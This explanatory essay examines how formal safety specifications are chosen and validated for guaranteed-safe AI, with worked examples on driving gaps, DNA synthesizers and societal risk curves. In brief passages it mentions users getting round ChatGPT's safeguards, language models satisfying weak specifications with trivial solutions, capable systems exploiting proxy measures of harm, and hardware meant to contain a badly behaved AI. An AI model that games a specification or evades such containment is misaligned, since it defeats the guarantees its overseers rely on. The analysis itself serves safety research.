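# Choosing and Certifying Formal Safety Specifications for Guaranteed-Safe AI

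## What a proof of safety leaves to be chosen

Guaranteed-safe AI is an approach in which developers give an AI system a quantitative safety guarantee, either a proof that the system stays within stated limits or a proven bound on the probability that it leaves them. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) introduced the term in the position paper *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. Their case for the approach starts from the weakness of testing, which can find failures for developers to repair but cannot rule out the failures that nobody found. ChatGPT went through several months of detailed evaluation, yet users got around its safety precautions within a day of its release.

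A guarantee of this kind rests on three components. The *world model* is a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect its surroundings. The *safety specification* is a mathematical statement of which behaviours or effects are acceptable. The *verifier* is the procedure that proves that the system meets the specification relative to the world model, or bounds the probability that it does. One application Dalrymple and colleagues list is a robot that helps people who need support at home. Its world model would cover the layout of the home and the movements of the people in it. The specification might forbid contact above a certain force. The verifier would take both, together with the robot's control software, and return a proof or a probability bound.

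Definition 3.1 of the paper sets out when a system counts as guaranteed-safe. The system must carry a quantitative guarantee that a world model, a specification and a verifier produce (developers may also use several world models and specifications, or probability distributions over them). Three conditions must hold:

- The specification encodes society's criteria for acceptable risk, which collective deliberation should ideally settle.
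- The verifier gives a quantitative guarantee that the system satisfies the specification with respect to the world model. A proof certificate qualifies, and so does a bound on the probability of failure or an estimate that converges on the right value as computation grows.
- The world model covers all potential future effects of the system and its environment that bear on the specification. Where feasible, it errs on the side of including too much.

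An appendix puts the definition in symbols. A policy π gives the probabilities of the system's next actions for each history of observations and actions. A world model m gives, for each state of the world and each action, a set of probability distributions over what happens next, because the modellers may not know which distribution is right. The specification ψ assigns every pair of policy and model a number ψ(π, m) between 0 and 1, and the verifier computes or estimates that number. The system is guaranteed-safe if the verifier's result lies in "some permissible set". People have to choose both ψ and the permissible set, because the definition fixes neither.

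### Verification and validation

Software engineers have long distinguished between *verification*, which checks that a system meets its specification, and *validation*, which checks that the specification describes what people want and need. *Requirements Engineering for Software and Systems* credits the software engineer Barry Boehm with two questions from 1984 that distinguish them: "am I building the right product?" for validation and "am I building the product right?" for verification.

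A program can be proved to meet its specification and still not do what the customer wanted. *claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a tool that compares specifications with the requirements behind them, gives the example of a program meant to sort a list. An engineer writes the specification "the output is in increasing order", or a[i] ≤ a[j] whenever i < j, where a[i] is the item at position i of the output. A program that ignores its input and always returns an empty list meets this specification, because an empty list has no two items out of order, so the verifier will accept it. The proof is correct, but the engineer forgot to require that the output hold the same items as the input. The verifier can't detect this omission because it works only from the program and the specification.

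An exercise from Princeton University has students write a "sort" that fills the array with zeros and prove that it satisfies the ordering condition. The students then repair the specification by requiring the output to contain the same items as the input, each the same number of times. The repaired specification may still be incomplete. *Another classic mis-specification*, a lecture slide from the University of Washington, mentions the further complication of stable sorting, which keeps items with equal keys in their original order. A clinic that sorts patients by urgency needs to specify stable sorting if it expects equally urgent patients to stay in order of arrival.

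Such gaps also occur outside the classroom. For *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) had language models write programs together with proofs for thousands of specifications in three formal languages, then inspected by hand a random sample of the programs that had passed the proof checker. Roughly 9% of the specifications in the sample were too weak, and another 15% were poor translations. In one of the languages, Dafny, the models met weak specifications with trivial solutions, which Bursuc and colleagues describe as correct behaviour because the solutions satisfied the formulas. Language models had translated many of these specifications, so the error rates are a poor guide to what engineers write for critical systems. *SpecAgent* (2026), a paper on AI agents that write specifications, notes that successful verification establishes only that program and specification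 are consistent.

AI safety researchers now divide their work into four separate tasks, each with its own open problems: specifying the properties a system should have, validating that those properties are desirable, building the system, and verifying that it has them. Verification cannot yet give strong assurance about how frontier systems will behave, though better methods may change that. Validation is difficult because people disagree about how AI systems should behave. Better methods will not remove that disagreement, though voting and similar procedures can balance people's views in a way that most accept.

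### One specification, four choices

Specifications for systems that act in the world often involve probability. A simple one reads: the probability that the system ever reaches a harmful state is at most one in a million. In symbols,

Pr(sₜ ∈ H for some time t ≥ 0) ≤ 10⁻⁶

where sₜ is the state of the world at time t and H is the set of harmful states. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest probabilistic computation tree logic as one language for such statements. It is a temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what happens over time, and in it the same condition shrinks to P≤10⁻⁶ [F harm], with F for "eventually". In the terms of the formal definition, ψ(π, m) is the probability of reaching H, and the permissible set runs from 0 to 10⁻⁶.

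Somebody has to decide what counts as harm before the formula means anything. Dalrymple and colleagues sketch a definition, offered only as a starting point, that uses causal models, which are sets of equations describing how some variables determine others. Each outcome receives a utility between 0 and 1, and the context supplies a default utility, the level that people would normally expect. An event causes harm if it brings about an outcome worse than the default when an alternative event would have brought about a better one. Suppose the robot serves dinner cold when it could have served it hot, and the modeller gives a cold dinner 0.6 and a hot one 0.9. If the modeller sets the default at 0.5 because the resident often went without dinner before the robot came, the cold dinner is not a harm. It becomes one if the modeller sets the default at 0.8 because a human carer would have served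 dinner hot on most days. The causal equations are the same in both cases, so the modeller's choice of default decides whether the robot caused harm.

The word "ever" sets an unlimited period, which is demanding. If the chance of harm is the same small p in every hour, independently of other hours, then the chance of harm within n hours is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, which approaches 1 as n grows. A specification can name a finite period instead, but then it matters a great deal whether the limit on the chance of harm applies to each hour or to the whole period. A limit of one in a million per hour allows a chance of about 8% over ten years of continuous use (87,600 hours). To keep the chance to one in a million over the whole ten years, the hourly chance must be no more than about one in 88 billion. Operators can also approve a system for a limited time, after which it shuts down or moves to a safe mode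 unless the verifier clears it again.

The probability also depends on where and how people use the system, because the verifier computes it from a world model of an *intended deployment*, meaning the stated tasks, users, surroundings and limits within which the system may operate. A figure for single-storey flats with one adult does not apply to a house with a staircase and a toddler. Deployments also change. Dalrymple and colleagues describe a self-driving car that completes a million miles without the test driver intervening. That record supports a failure rate below about one in a million miles, but only in the same conditions, and that bound may stop holding if human drivers become more aggressive around such cars.

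A proof of safety also leaves the probability bound to be chosen. One in a million may look strict for one robot, but across a million robots it allows one, on average, to reach a harmful state. The formula also puts a bruise and a death under a single limit if H contains both. A societal risk curve, which plots accident frequency against number of deaths, instead limits how often accidents of each size may happen. Engineers can compute whether a system stays below such a curve, but the computation does not determine where the curve should lie.

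### Eight levels of specification

How much a specification covers is a further matter. Dalrymple and colleagues place approaches on a scale from 0 to 7, in order of how much safety each would grant if developers implemented it successfully. For the household robot, the scale might look like this:

| Level | What serves as the specification | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | The maker ships the robot without stating any limits |
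| 1 | The intuitions and preferences of human judges | A panel of carers watches the robot at work and scores it |
| 2 | A text in ordinary language, which a black-box AI system interprets | "Be gentle with people", as a language model reads it |
| 3 | Hand-written formal statements of limited properties | The arm never moves faster than 0.25 metres per second |
| 4 | A logical formula in which neural networks supply some of the concepts | The arm never exceeds that speed near a person, and a neural network decides what a person is |
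| 5 | Parts that AI systems write and humans audit, combined into a whole | AI-written rules for stairs, hot pans and medicines, after human auditors have checked every part |
| 6 | Hand-written formal statements of comprehensive properties | A formal definition of harm to anyone in the home |
| 7 | A complete encoding of everything that humans might want, in all contexts | A formula that settles every situation the robot could meet, in line with everyone's wishes |

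Dalrymple and colleagues sort the levels of this scale into those that belong to the family of guaranteed-safe approaches, those that may belong depending on details the descriptions leave open, and those that fail to provide a high-assurance quantitative guarantee. Level 0 cannot satisfy Definition 3.1 because the verifier has nothing to check. Levels 1 and 2 fit the definition poorly, because the judges at Level 1 give opinions but no formula, and the meaning of the text at Level 2 depends on an AI system that nobody can inspect. From Level 3 upwards the verifier has a formal statement to check, although at Level 4 part of its meaning again depends on a neural network.

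The scale ranks approaches by what they would achieve if they succeeded, not by what developers can do today. Engineers routinely write specifications for automatic controllers, proving, for example, that a drone stays within a safe region. The work is harder in more open-ended settings. To prove that a chatbot never gives harmful advice, developers would need a very detailed model of the world, because the effects of advice depend on many facts about the person who follows it. A correct rule at Level 3 may therefore protect a resident better than a flawed comprehensive definition at Level 6.

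### What makes a specification adequate

A specification is *adequate* if every system that meets it, including those its writers never imagined, would be acceptably safe in the intended deployment. The ordering condition might be harmless when programmers are trying to sort and would not think of returning an empty list. It fails when an automated search looks for any program that passes the check. Dalrymple and colleagues connect this to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. A stand-in for harm that tracks human judgement in ordinary use can diverge from that judgement when a capable system optimises against the stand-in, so a specification may have to be more accurate for a stronger system.

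Forbidding more actions does not by itself make a specification adequate. A robot that never leaves its charger obeys every speed limit, but a resident who relies on it for medicine may come to harm. Inaction can also be dangerous for a self-driving car in traffic, because nobody can safely switch off its controller without a backup.

Anyone who calls a specification adequate is claiming both that systems which meet it will have certain effects at certain rates in this deployment, and that those effects are acceptable at those rates. Trials and accident records provide evidence about what the effects will be, but they do not settle how many injuries a year are tolerable or who may impose that risk on whom.

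A proof inside the formal system establishes neither claim. In the formula above, H is a set of states in a model, and every step of the proof would still be valid if an engineer renamed it from "harm" to "blue". Checking whether the states in H match the injuries that can happen in an actual kitchen requires evidence about the kitchen.

At some point, a person has to judge whether a specification is adequate by comparing a formula with something that is not a formula. A proof that whatever meets the specification also meets a second formula for "acceptably safe" can help, since it can reduce a long list of speed and force limits to one short statement that a layperson can judge. But the second formula is itself a specification, and somebody must judge whether it is adequate. Lahiri (2024) reaches the same conclusion about ordinary programs in *Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization*.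 Checking a program against a specification is mechanical, but there is "no algorithmic way" of ensuring that the specification matches what the user intended, because the intention exists only in informal language.

Dalrymple and colleagues accept that specification is hard, but argue that most other approaches to AI safety also need a formal statement of what the system should do. They add that a written specification has a political advantage, because regulators and outside observers can read it and challenge its assumptions. Both points seem right, but neither explains how to arrive at a specification that deserves trust.

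There are four competing views on how to choose a safety specification. Some engineers and researchers would keep to narrow specifications, written by specialists for systems with closely bounded tasks. Others want a public decision to set the limits on risk, with engineers working to those limits. A more recent proposal is to have AI systems draft specifications or learn them from data, subject to human review. Critics of all three approaches argue that nobody can specify harm formally, at least for general-purpose systems. The dispute depends partly on how often verified systems have failed because the specification was wrong, and on whether testing can expose a wrong specification before anyone relies on it. It also depends on how much of the guarantee still holds if the specification is in doubt, and on whether a body independent of the developer could certify a specification as adequate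 for a stated deployment.

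## Narrow specifications written by engineers

Engineers who verify aircraft controllers and computer chips choose a property they can state exactly, such as a minimum distance between two vehicles, and prove that the system keeps to it. They rarely try to define harm. Supporters of narrow specifications would take the same approach to AI, which is Level 3 on the scale of Dalrymple and colleagues.

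Narrow specifications are appealing largely because they leave people little to take on trust. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, expect powerful AI systems to find proofs that no human could follow. Humans would need to understand only the specification and the proof checker, which can be a few hundred lines long. A short list of speed and distance limits meets this need because an engineer can read all of it and dispute any line.

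### Specifying the whole system

It is hard to write a formal specification for the module in a self-driving car that distinguishes people from other objects, because somebody would have to define mathematically how a person appears to a camera, including a person in a wheelchair or behind an umbrella. In *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2016) think some such definitions may be impossible to write, and argue that engineers should instead specify the behaviour of the entire system, or of a subsystem that they can describe precisely. For the car, the property might be that it keeps a minimum distance from every object while it is moving. This property makes no reference to images or neural networks, and an outside observer could check it by measuring distances. A rough specification of the module, inferred from its behaviour, is still useful for testing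 it.

The recogniser's mistakes still matter, because a car that fails to detect a cyclist will not keep its distance from one. Seshia and colleagues therefore want designers to work out which assumptions about the surroundings are enough to guarantee the property, and to choose assumptions that the car can monitor as it drives. The car can then detect when an assumption stops holding and the guarantee no longer applies.

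Nautilus' *How to Guarantee the Safety of Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) describes how Sayan Mitra and his team at the University of Illinois have applied a similar idea to perception. They assume that the vehicle would be safe if it perceived its surroundings perfectly. They then work out how much error the perception system introduces, and prove that the vehicle stays safe as long as the error remains within a stated band. Similarly, a driver whose speedometer is never off by more than 5 miles per hour can avoid speeding by staying 5 below the limit. The team has proved the safety of lane tracking for cars and of landing systems for aircraft. But its assurance that a given neural network stays within the band is statistical, and depends on conditions such as fog and glare. The system-level approach makes the specification easier to write, but moves some of the difficulty into the world model.

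### Machines that cannot do one dangerous thing

Tegmark and Omohundro would extend narrow guarantees to physical devices. Their *provably compliant hardware* operates under a "provable contract", in which secure circuitry checks each action against a formal specification before allowing it. Their examples include a plane that will not fly into buildings and a graphics processor that runs only programs that come with a proof of compliance. Dalrymple and colleagues add a DNA synthesizer that provably cannot make certain pathogens, and AI chips that work only in a permitted area or for a limited time.

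None of these devices needs a theory of human values. Tegmark and Omohundro argue that properties which are easy to specify can already bring large gains, in reply to the complaint that provable safety is premature while nobody can formalise "Don't harm humans". For example, it is easy to specify that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials, and a machine that met this specification would stop outsiders from stealing or misusing a powerful AI system. The protection would hold even if the AI system requesting access was badly behaved, because no system, however intelligent, can do what is provably impossible.

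"Provably impossible" means impossible relative to a model. Dalrymple and colleagues mention that attackers have broken formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the underlying hardware. As a remedy, they follow Tegmark and Omohundro in describing how to start with simple components whose proofs cover the physics, then build larger systems from them. For example, a sensor could erase its secret keys when somebody tampers with it, so that other devices stop trusting its signals.

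### From a hazard to a formula

A narrow property needs a reason behind it, and engineers usually find that reason through hazard analysis, a systematic search for the ways in which a system could contribute to a loss. Tegmark and Omohundro point to the approach in Nancy Leveson's textbook *Engineering a Safer World*. In their summary, the analyst models the potential harm, the abilities of any adversary, and the surrounding system that makes the harm possible. For the DNA synthesizer, the steps from hazard to formula might run like this:

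1. **Name the loss.** People die from a pathogen that somebody built with the machine's help. Deciding which losses count is a value judgement, though few would dispute this one.
2. **Name the hazard**, the condition of the machine that can lead to the loss. Here it is that the machine has produced DNA encoding a dangerous pathogen. Virologists have to supply the justification, by showing which sequences are dangerous.
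3. **Find out how the controls could let the hazard arise.** The machine might start work before screening ends, or screen one order and build another. Somebody might also have edited the list of forbidden sequences. The analysts can show that they searched carefully, but they cannot prove that they found everything.
4. **State a safety constraint.** The machine may build only strands that it has screened against a protected list, and must reject any strand that contains a listed sequence. This is justified if the hazard cannot arise while the constraint holds, which requires the list to be complete.
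5. **Write the constraint as a formula.** Let L be the list and x(t) the strand that the machine has built by time t. The core of the specification is then: for every time t and every sequence s in L, s does not occur in x(t). The justification is that the symbols mean what the words meant.

Verification begins only after the last step. It can prove that the control software and hardware never let a listed sequence through, but it cannot detect that virologists left a pathogen off the list, or that "occur in" requires an exact match and so lets through a sequence with one letter changed. Deriving the specification in steps makes such mistakes easier to find, because each step contains a claim that a particular kind of expert can examine. For example, a virologist can criticise the list without reading any code.

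### Conservative specifications

An engineer who worries about altered sequences can forbid every strand that closely resembles a listed one. This makes the specification *conservative*, which means that meeting it is sufficient for safety but not necessary. The set of behaviours it permits, Φ, is a subset of the set of behaviours that are actually safe, S. The engineer only has to find a region well inside S and doesn't need to know exactly where S ends. This helps a lot when people agree about the clear cases but disagree about the borderline ones.

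Broad restrictions make a system less useful. A broad similarity rule on a synthesizer would block researchers who work on vaccines or on harmless relatives of a dangerous virus. AI safety researchers have proposed some far more drastic conditions. Dalrymple and colleagues mention the condition that an AI system should have no incentive to influence any part of the outside world, which would also rule out most of the things people would want the system to do.

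Engineers call the freedom that safety constraints leave a system its *permissiveness*. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (Koopman, Osyk and Weast, 2019) gives an example of too little permissiveness on a street of parked cars, where a child could run out from behind any car. If a self-driving car assumed that every parked car hid a child waiting for the worst possible moment, there would be gridlock all day. Very defensive driving can also create danger by confusing other drivers.

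### A safe following distance

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of driving rules from the company Mobileye, shows what a hand-written specification can achieve. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) begins with the limits of road testing. Human drivers have about one fatal accident per million hours of driving. To show that a car is a thousand times safer, a company would have to drive it for roughly 30 billion miles and repeat the test after each change to the planning software.

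No one can prove that a car will never crash. On a busy motorway, a car surrounded by other cars can't escape if one of them swerves into it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore replace "never be in an accident" with "never cause an accident", which they base on the legal duty to take reasonable care. They break this duty into five common-sense rules, including "do not hit someone from behind".

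To turn that rule into mathematics, they describe a worst case. The front car suddenly brakes, at a rate of at most B. The rear car takes a response time ρ to react, and during that time it may even be accelerating, at a rate of at most a. After that it brakes at a rate of at least b until it stops. The gap is safe if the cars do not collide under these conditions. With v for the speed of the rear car and w for the speed of the front car, the smallest safe gap is

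d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² / (2b) − w² / (2B)

or zero if the result is negative. The first two terms give the distance that the rear car covers before it brakes. The next is its braking distance from the speed it has reached by then, and the last is the braking distance of the front car.

Suppose that both cars travel at 30 m/s (108 km/h), the response time is 0.5 s, the rear car accelerates at up to 3 m/s², and the front car brakes at up to 8 m/s². The required gap then depends on how hard the rear car can count on braking:

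| | Rear car brakes at 4 m/s² | Rear car brakes at 6 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| Rear car, before braking | 15 m | 15 m |
| Rear car, while braking | 124 m | 83 m |
| Front car, while braking | 56 m | 56 m |
| Required gap | 83 m | 42 m |

A driver who stays two seconds behind the car in front leaves 60 metres at this speed, which meets the specification in the right-hand column but violates the one in the left-hand column. Both columns use the same theorem with a different chosen number. A car that keeps 42 metres because its makers assumed it would brake at 6 m/s² can hit the car in front if it manages only 4 m/s² on a wet road, even though the proof contains no error.

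The proof shows that a car that obeys the rule now will stay safe later. When the gap falls below d, the car must give the "proper response": it may accelerate at no more than a during the response time, and must then brake at b or harder until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. By the definition of d, this response ends without a collision. The same argument applies each time the gap becomes too small, so it covers the whole journey. The car therefore only has to check one inequality at each moment, and does not have to predict the traffic minutes ahead. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) repeats the proof in a theorem prover, so that a computer checks it, and shows that no collisions occur in movement along the lane.

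Designers can use the rule to supervise a driving system that they cannot verify. *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) describes a design in which an advanced automated driver controls the car until the gap becomes unsafe. A simple backup controller then carries out the proper response and hands control back once the gap is comfortably safe. The guarantee depends on the backup controller and the switch, so it holds however complex the advanced driver is.

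The need for a proof also influenced what went into the specification. A driver who sees a lorry approaching fast from behind might speed up a little to soften or avoid the impact. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues considered requiring this but left it out, because the duty to accelerate away from the lorry could contradict the duty to brake for the car in front. Without this requirement, a car can work out its duty towards each other vehicle separately and follow the strictest. Adding it would mean considering all the vehicles together, which takes more computation and a different proof. An engineer may accept leaving it out for convenience, but that reason has nothing to do with what makes driving safe.

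### Choosing the numbers

The rear car cannot inspect the brakes of the car ahead, so it has to assume a value for B, the hardest braking to expect from that car. A higher value covers more cars but lengthens the gap. With an infinite value, the rear car must treat every vehicle ahead as if it were standing still, and the gap in the example grows from 83 metres to 139. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues accept that their mathematics can't determine such values and want regulation to set reasonable ones. They expect the values to differ between robotic and human drivers, and between dry roads and ice.

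In 2022, the engineering body IEEE published an industry standard on such assumptions, IEEE 2846. According to IEEE, it defines a minimum set of reasonable assumptions and foreseeable scenarios that developers of safety-related driving models must consider. *Metrics and Assumptions in Safety Assurance*, a 2020 slide presentation on the project, gives the example of how hard a self-driving car should assume the car ahead can brake.

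The standard requires developers to address that question but lets them choose the number. A status report by IEEE (2022) mentions an accompanying literature review on how road users move, which developers can consult for plausible values. A recommended practice by IEEE (2024) describes ways to identify values for a given scenario and validate them by examining how the safety model then behaves. IEEE's working group says that developers can work towards "different kinds of performance targets" and that compliance does not guarantee the safety of the overall system. Two manufacturers could therefore follow the same guidance and arrive at 83 and 42 metres, unless something else, such as UN driving regulations, fixes a limit.

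Koopman and colleagues doubt that any single set of numbers will do. Intel, which then owned Mobileye, funded their critique, and their co-author Jack Weast chaired the IEEE working group until 2022. One objection is that a limit on another car's braking may hold most of the time but not always. Most vehicles are not designed to brake harder than 1 g, about 9.8 m/s², but better tyres or brakes can raise the figure, and a boulder that falls on the road can stop a car faster than any brakes. The 8 m/s² in the example is already below 1 g, and raising it to 1 g would add about 10 metres to either gap.

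Assuming the worst value for every variable makes the car useless. Koopman and colleagues calculate that two cars travelling at 25 m/s need a gap of between 1.4 and 727 metres, depending on how well each can brake. The longest gap applies when the rear car is on ice and the front car has excellent grip, and nobody would tolerate it on a warm summer day.

They also found a case that the original analysis did not cover. The formula compares the two cars' stopping points, which is enough if the front car can brake harder than the rear one. If the rear car can brake harder, it may hit the front car while both are still slowing down, even though its calculated stopping point is behind the front car's. If the front car in the earlier example can brake at only 3 m/s² and the rear car at 8 m/s², the original formula requires no gap, but the rear car gains about 1.7 metres on the front car before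 their speeds match. The definition in words ruled out every collision, but the formula that replaced it allows this one.

Koopman and colleagues propose to divide the intended deployment into many smaller ones, such as "flat dry road" and "icy hill", each with strict bounds on the values. Engineers would prove a following distance for each, and the car would switch between them as conditions changed. The proofs would stay exact, and the uncertainty would lie in whether the car had recognised its conditions correctly. The car could be more cautious when a ball rolls into the street or the temperature drops near a bridge. Koopman and colleagues prefer this to choosing "worst" values that hold only with some probability, which in their view "simply buries the problem".

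Better measurements would narrow the range of reasonable numbers but would not determine which one to choose. Data on how often cars brake harder than 8 m/s² cannot settle how often it is acceptable for a following car to have too little room to stop, or how much delay other drivers should accept to prevent it. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021), a study of RSS in formal logic, makes a similar point about the model as a whole. RSS permits assertive driving and forbids aggressive driving, and where the line between them belongs depends on what a particular society accepts.

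### Ranking the rules

A car that follows many rules will sometimes be unable to obey them all. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky et al., 2019) describes a method that the self-driving company nuTonomy used for such conflicts. Each rule gives every possible outcome a score, where zero means full compliance and higher scores mean worse violations. The score for a speed limit might be the time the car spends above it. For collisions with people, it might be the kinetic energy their bodies absorb, so that a car that cannot avoid a collision will at least slow down as much as possible.

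A *rulebook* is a set of such rules together with a ranking. Outcome x counts as at least as good as outcome y if, for every rule that x violates more than y does, there is a higher-ranked rule that x violates less. The ranking may be partial, and manufacturers can then rank the remaining pairs of rules. For example, if avoiding collisions ranks above keeping to the lane, a car crosses a double white line when that is the only way to avoid an obstacle in its lane.

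Other rankings are harder to agree on. In one simulated test, a car is travelling at 9.5 m/s when two vehicles suddenly appear about 12 metres ahead, one in each lane, both moving slowly towards it. Even at the test's braking limit, the car can't stop in time. If all collisions rank equally, it swerves into the opposite lane, because the longer path gives it more room to slow down before it hits the vehicle there. If avoiding collisions for which the car is at fault takes priority over avoiding those that others cause, it stays in its own lane and hits the vehicle that is on the wrong side of the road. This protects the manufacturer from liability but makes the impact harder. The two sets of rules differ only in whether they distinguish collisions by fault, and no proof can establish which is right.

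A complete ranking is also very rigid, because no gain on a lower rule can make up for even a slight loss on a higher one. If clearance from parked cars outranks keeping to the lane, the car will cross the line to gain the last centimetre of required clearance. The required clearance is another number that somebody must choose. Censi and colleagues suggest learning it from data so that the car fits in with local driving habits, while ranking the safety rules above the clearance rule.

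Their production software had about 15 rules, for a limited area of operation. They estimated that covering all the traffic rules of Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, including rare ones such as not scaring farm animals. Only the top priority, human safety, seemed settled to them. They thought the important priorities on safety and liability should be set by regulation after public debate, leaving engineers to formalise the rules and fill in the details.

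### Harms that narrow properties leave out

Making a car keep a perfect following distance does little to prevent the harms from AI that people fear most, such as an engineered pandemic, mass manipulation, or the loss of human control over powerful systems. Critics of narrow specifications say these harms cannot be described just as properties of single machines, and many add that harm cannot be formally defined at all.

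Tegmark and Omohundro answer that large harms need many smaller steps, which bounded guarantees can block. In a scenario they take from a survey of catastrophic risks, terrorists use AI to design a virus, hire a laboratory to make its DNA, spread it with drones, and send out propaganda through automated accounts. Tegmark and Omohundro would put a barrier at each stage. Design software would release only designs with a proof of safety, and graphics processors would run only certified programs. DNA synthesizers and drones would need proofs before operating, and social media platforms would require proof that an account belongs to a human. The attackers would have to get past every barrier, so any one that holds is enough to stop them.

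If three barriers fail independently, and each fails once in a hundred attempts, all three will fail together only once in a million. But independence is a strong assumption. If the design software and the synthesizer rely on the same list of pathogens, a virus missing from the list gets past both. Attackers will also look for equipment without barriers, which is why Tegmark and Omohundro call for global standards that bind every supplier of powerful hardware.

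Some of the barriers need broader specifications than they appear to. Engineers can already write a specification for a synthesizer that rejects listed sequences. But design software that releases only molecules "provably safe for humans" would need a model of human biology and a definition of safety for people, so that step in the chain still depends on a concept that is difficult to specify. Tegmark and Omohundro would have humans write the specifications, with help from AI. They list as an open problem which general principles can be made precise enough to serve as specifications.

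Guarantees can also conflict. For example, a car cannot always obey both a duty to accelerate away from a lorry and a duty to brake for the car in front, though each seems reasonable. Before engineers can combine such guarantees, they have to show that the duties never conflict or decide which takes priority.

The reply is strongest when a harm requires equipment that somebody can lock. For example, synthetic DNA has to be made by a machine, which can check the sequence. But a chatbot can talk a lonely person into self-harm through conversation alone, and no engineer has yet written a property that distinguishes that conversation from a kind one.

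## Specifications set by public decision

Keeping 42 metres behind the car in front lets more cars use a motorway than keeping 83 metres, but it puts people in more danger if a car's brakes are weaker than its makers assumed. Whoever chooses between these distances decides how much risk some road users will bear for the convenience of others. Engineers can work out the consequences of each choice, but their expertise gives them no special right to choose. Some researchers therefore justify a specification by the procedure used to set it. On this view, a limit on risk deserves respect if the people exposed to the risk had a fair say in it.

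The definition of guaranteed-safe AI also supports setting specifications by public decision, since it requires a specification that encodes society's criteria for acceptable risk. Dalrymple and colleagues want outsiders to be able to challenge a specification's assumptions. They cite other safety-critical industries, where developers must state every assumption behind the claim that a system meets the required risk threshold. In *Where Should Society Draw the Line?*, Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026) take it as an ethical premise that when a society decides which options to permit, the decision's legitimacy ultimately depends on how well it represents and respects the input of the people it affects.

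### Limits on large accidents

*Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, a 2001 account of how the UK's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), reaches decisions, sets two thresholds for the risk that industrial hazards pose to an individual. A risk above the upper threshold is normally unacceptable whatever its benefits. This threshold is a 1 in 1,000 chance of death per year for workers, and 1 in 10,000 for members of the public who have a risk imposed on them for the sake of wider society. A risk below the lower threshold, 1 in a million per year for both groups, is broadly acceptable. Between the thresholds, people tolerate a risk for its benefits as long as the operator keeps it as low as reasonably practicable. Allowing a worker to face ten times as much risk as a neighbour is a judgement about who should bear the danger, and no study of chemical plants could show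 that it is right.

Limits on individual risk don't depend on how many people die at once. If a plant exposes each of 10,000 neighbours to a 1 in 100,000 chance of death per year, well inside the limit, that could mean an average of one death every ten years or one disaster every 10,000 years that kills 1,000 people. Under a separate criterion, HSE treats the risk of an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if its estimated frequency is more than 1 in 5,000 per year.

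This criterion supplies one point on a societal risk curve. To draw the rest, somebody has to decide how quickly the permitted frequency should fall as the number of deaths rises. The simplest curve is a straight line on a graph with logarithmic axes:

F(N) = (1/5,000) × (50/N)ᵃ

Here F(N) is the highest permitted frequency, per year, of accidents that kill N or more people, and the slope of the line is −a. The choice of slope makes a large difference:

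| Number of deaths | Permitted frequency per year, slope −1 | Permitted frequency per year, slope −2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or more | 1 in 100 | 1 in 2 |
| 10 or more | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 200 |
| 50 or more | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 5,000 |
| 1,000 or more | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 2 million |

The plant with the rare disaster satisfies HSE's criterion at 50 deaths but breaks both lines at 1,000.

A line with a slope steeper than −1 expresses a special aversion to disasters, and accident statistics cannot settle whether that aversion is justified. One could defend it because a disaster can destroy a whole community and overwhelm its hospitals. Someone who thinks every death matters equally, however many others die on the same day, has no reason to choose the steeper line.

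The steeper line also allows more frequent accidents with fewer than 50 deaths, because both lines pass through the same point. Adding up F(N) for every N from 1 to 1,000 gives the average number of deaths per year at a site that runs exactly at the limit and cannot kill more than 1,000 people. This average is about 0.07 for a slope of −1 and about 0.8 for a slope of −2. A public that chose the steeper line out of fear of disasters would therefore permit about eleven times as many deaths on average, unless it set a separate limit on small accidents.

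HSE's guidance on the slope has been inconsistent. Its *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH* (ALARP is "as low as reasonably practicable" and COMAH is "Control of Major Accident Hazards") treats the criterion as a point on a line of slope −1. This guidance, written for inspectors of major hazard sites and since withdrawn, also mentions research that questioned giving large accidents extra mathematical weight, and tells inspectors to rely on the average number of deaths instead. But HSE's *COMAH Safety Reports* quotes internal guidance that judgements about the cost of safety measures should reflect "large numbers of people being killed in one go".

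The figure of 1 in 5,000 comes from a study of the industrial installations at Canvey Island on the Thames. Parliament discussed reports on the danger to nearby residents, and ministers decided that the risk, after improvements, was just tolerable. A government advisory committee later endorsed the limit for the transport of hazardous goods. Supporters of public decision can cite this as a case in which elected politicians who had seen the risk estimates accepted responsibility for a number. But the ministers were judging one group of existing plants. HSE warns that the criterion may not suit very different risks, such as a burst dam or a crush in a sports stadium, and calls its criteria guidelines rather than rigid benchmarks.

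A similar curve could serve as a specification for an AI system. For each N, the specification would require that the probability of N or more deaths within a year be at most F(N). Dalrymple and colleagues suggest specifications of this form, in which several inequalities on the probabilities of reaching certain states must all hold.

But the public would also have to decide whether the curve applies to each plant an AI system controls or to the system wherever it runs. HSE's criterion covers a single major industrial activity. If the same AI system controlled 1,000 chemical plants, each exactly at the limit, an accident with 50 or more deaths would happen about once every five years. Copies of the same software may also share a fault, in which case many plants could fail together.

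### Combining different tolerances

At Canvey Island, ministers decided on everyone's behalf. Another option is to ask the affected groups what limits they want and combine their answers by a rule. Suppose an AI system will control a chemical plant, and three groups name their preferred limit on the yearly chance of a fatal accident. Nearby residents say 1 in a million, the workers 1 in 100,000 and the operator 1 in 1,000. Nobody asks for zero, because a stricter limit makes the plant more expensive to run and could force it to close.

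Averaging the answers gives a limit of about 1 in 3,000. The most permissive answer dominates an average of probabilities, which gives the operator a reason to exaggerate. It could move the average to the 1 in 1,000 it really prefers by claiming to want about 1 in 335.

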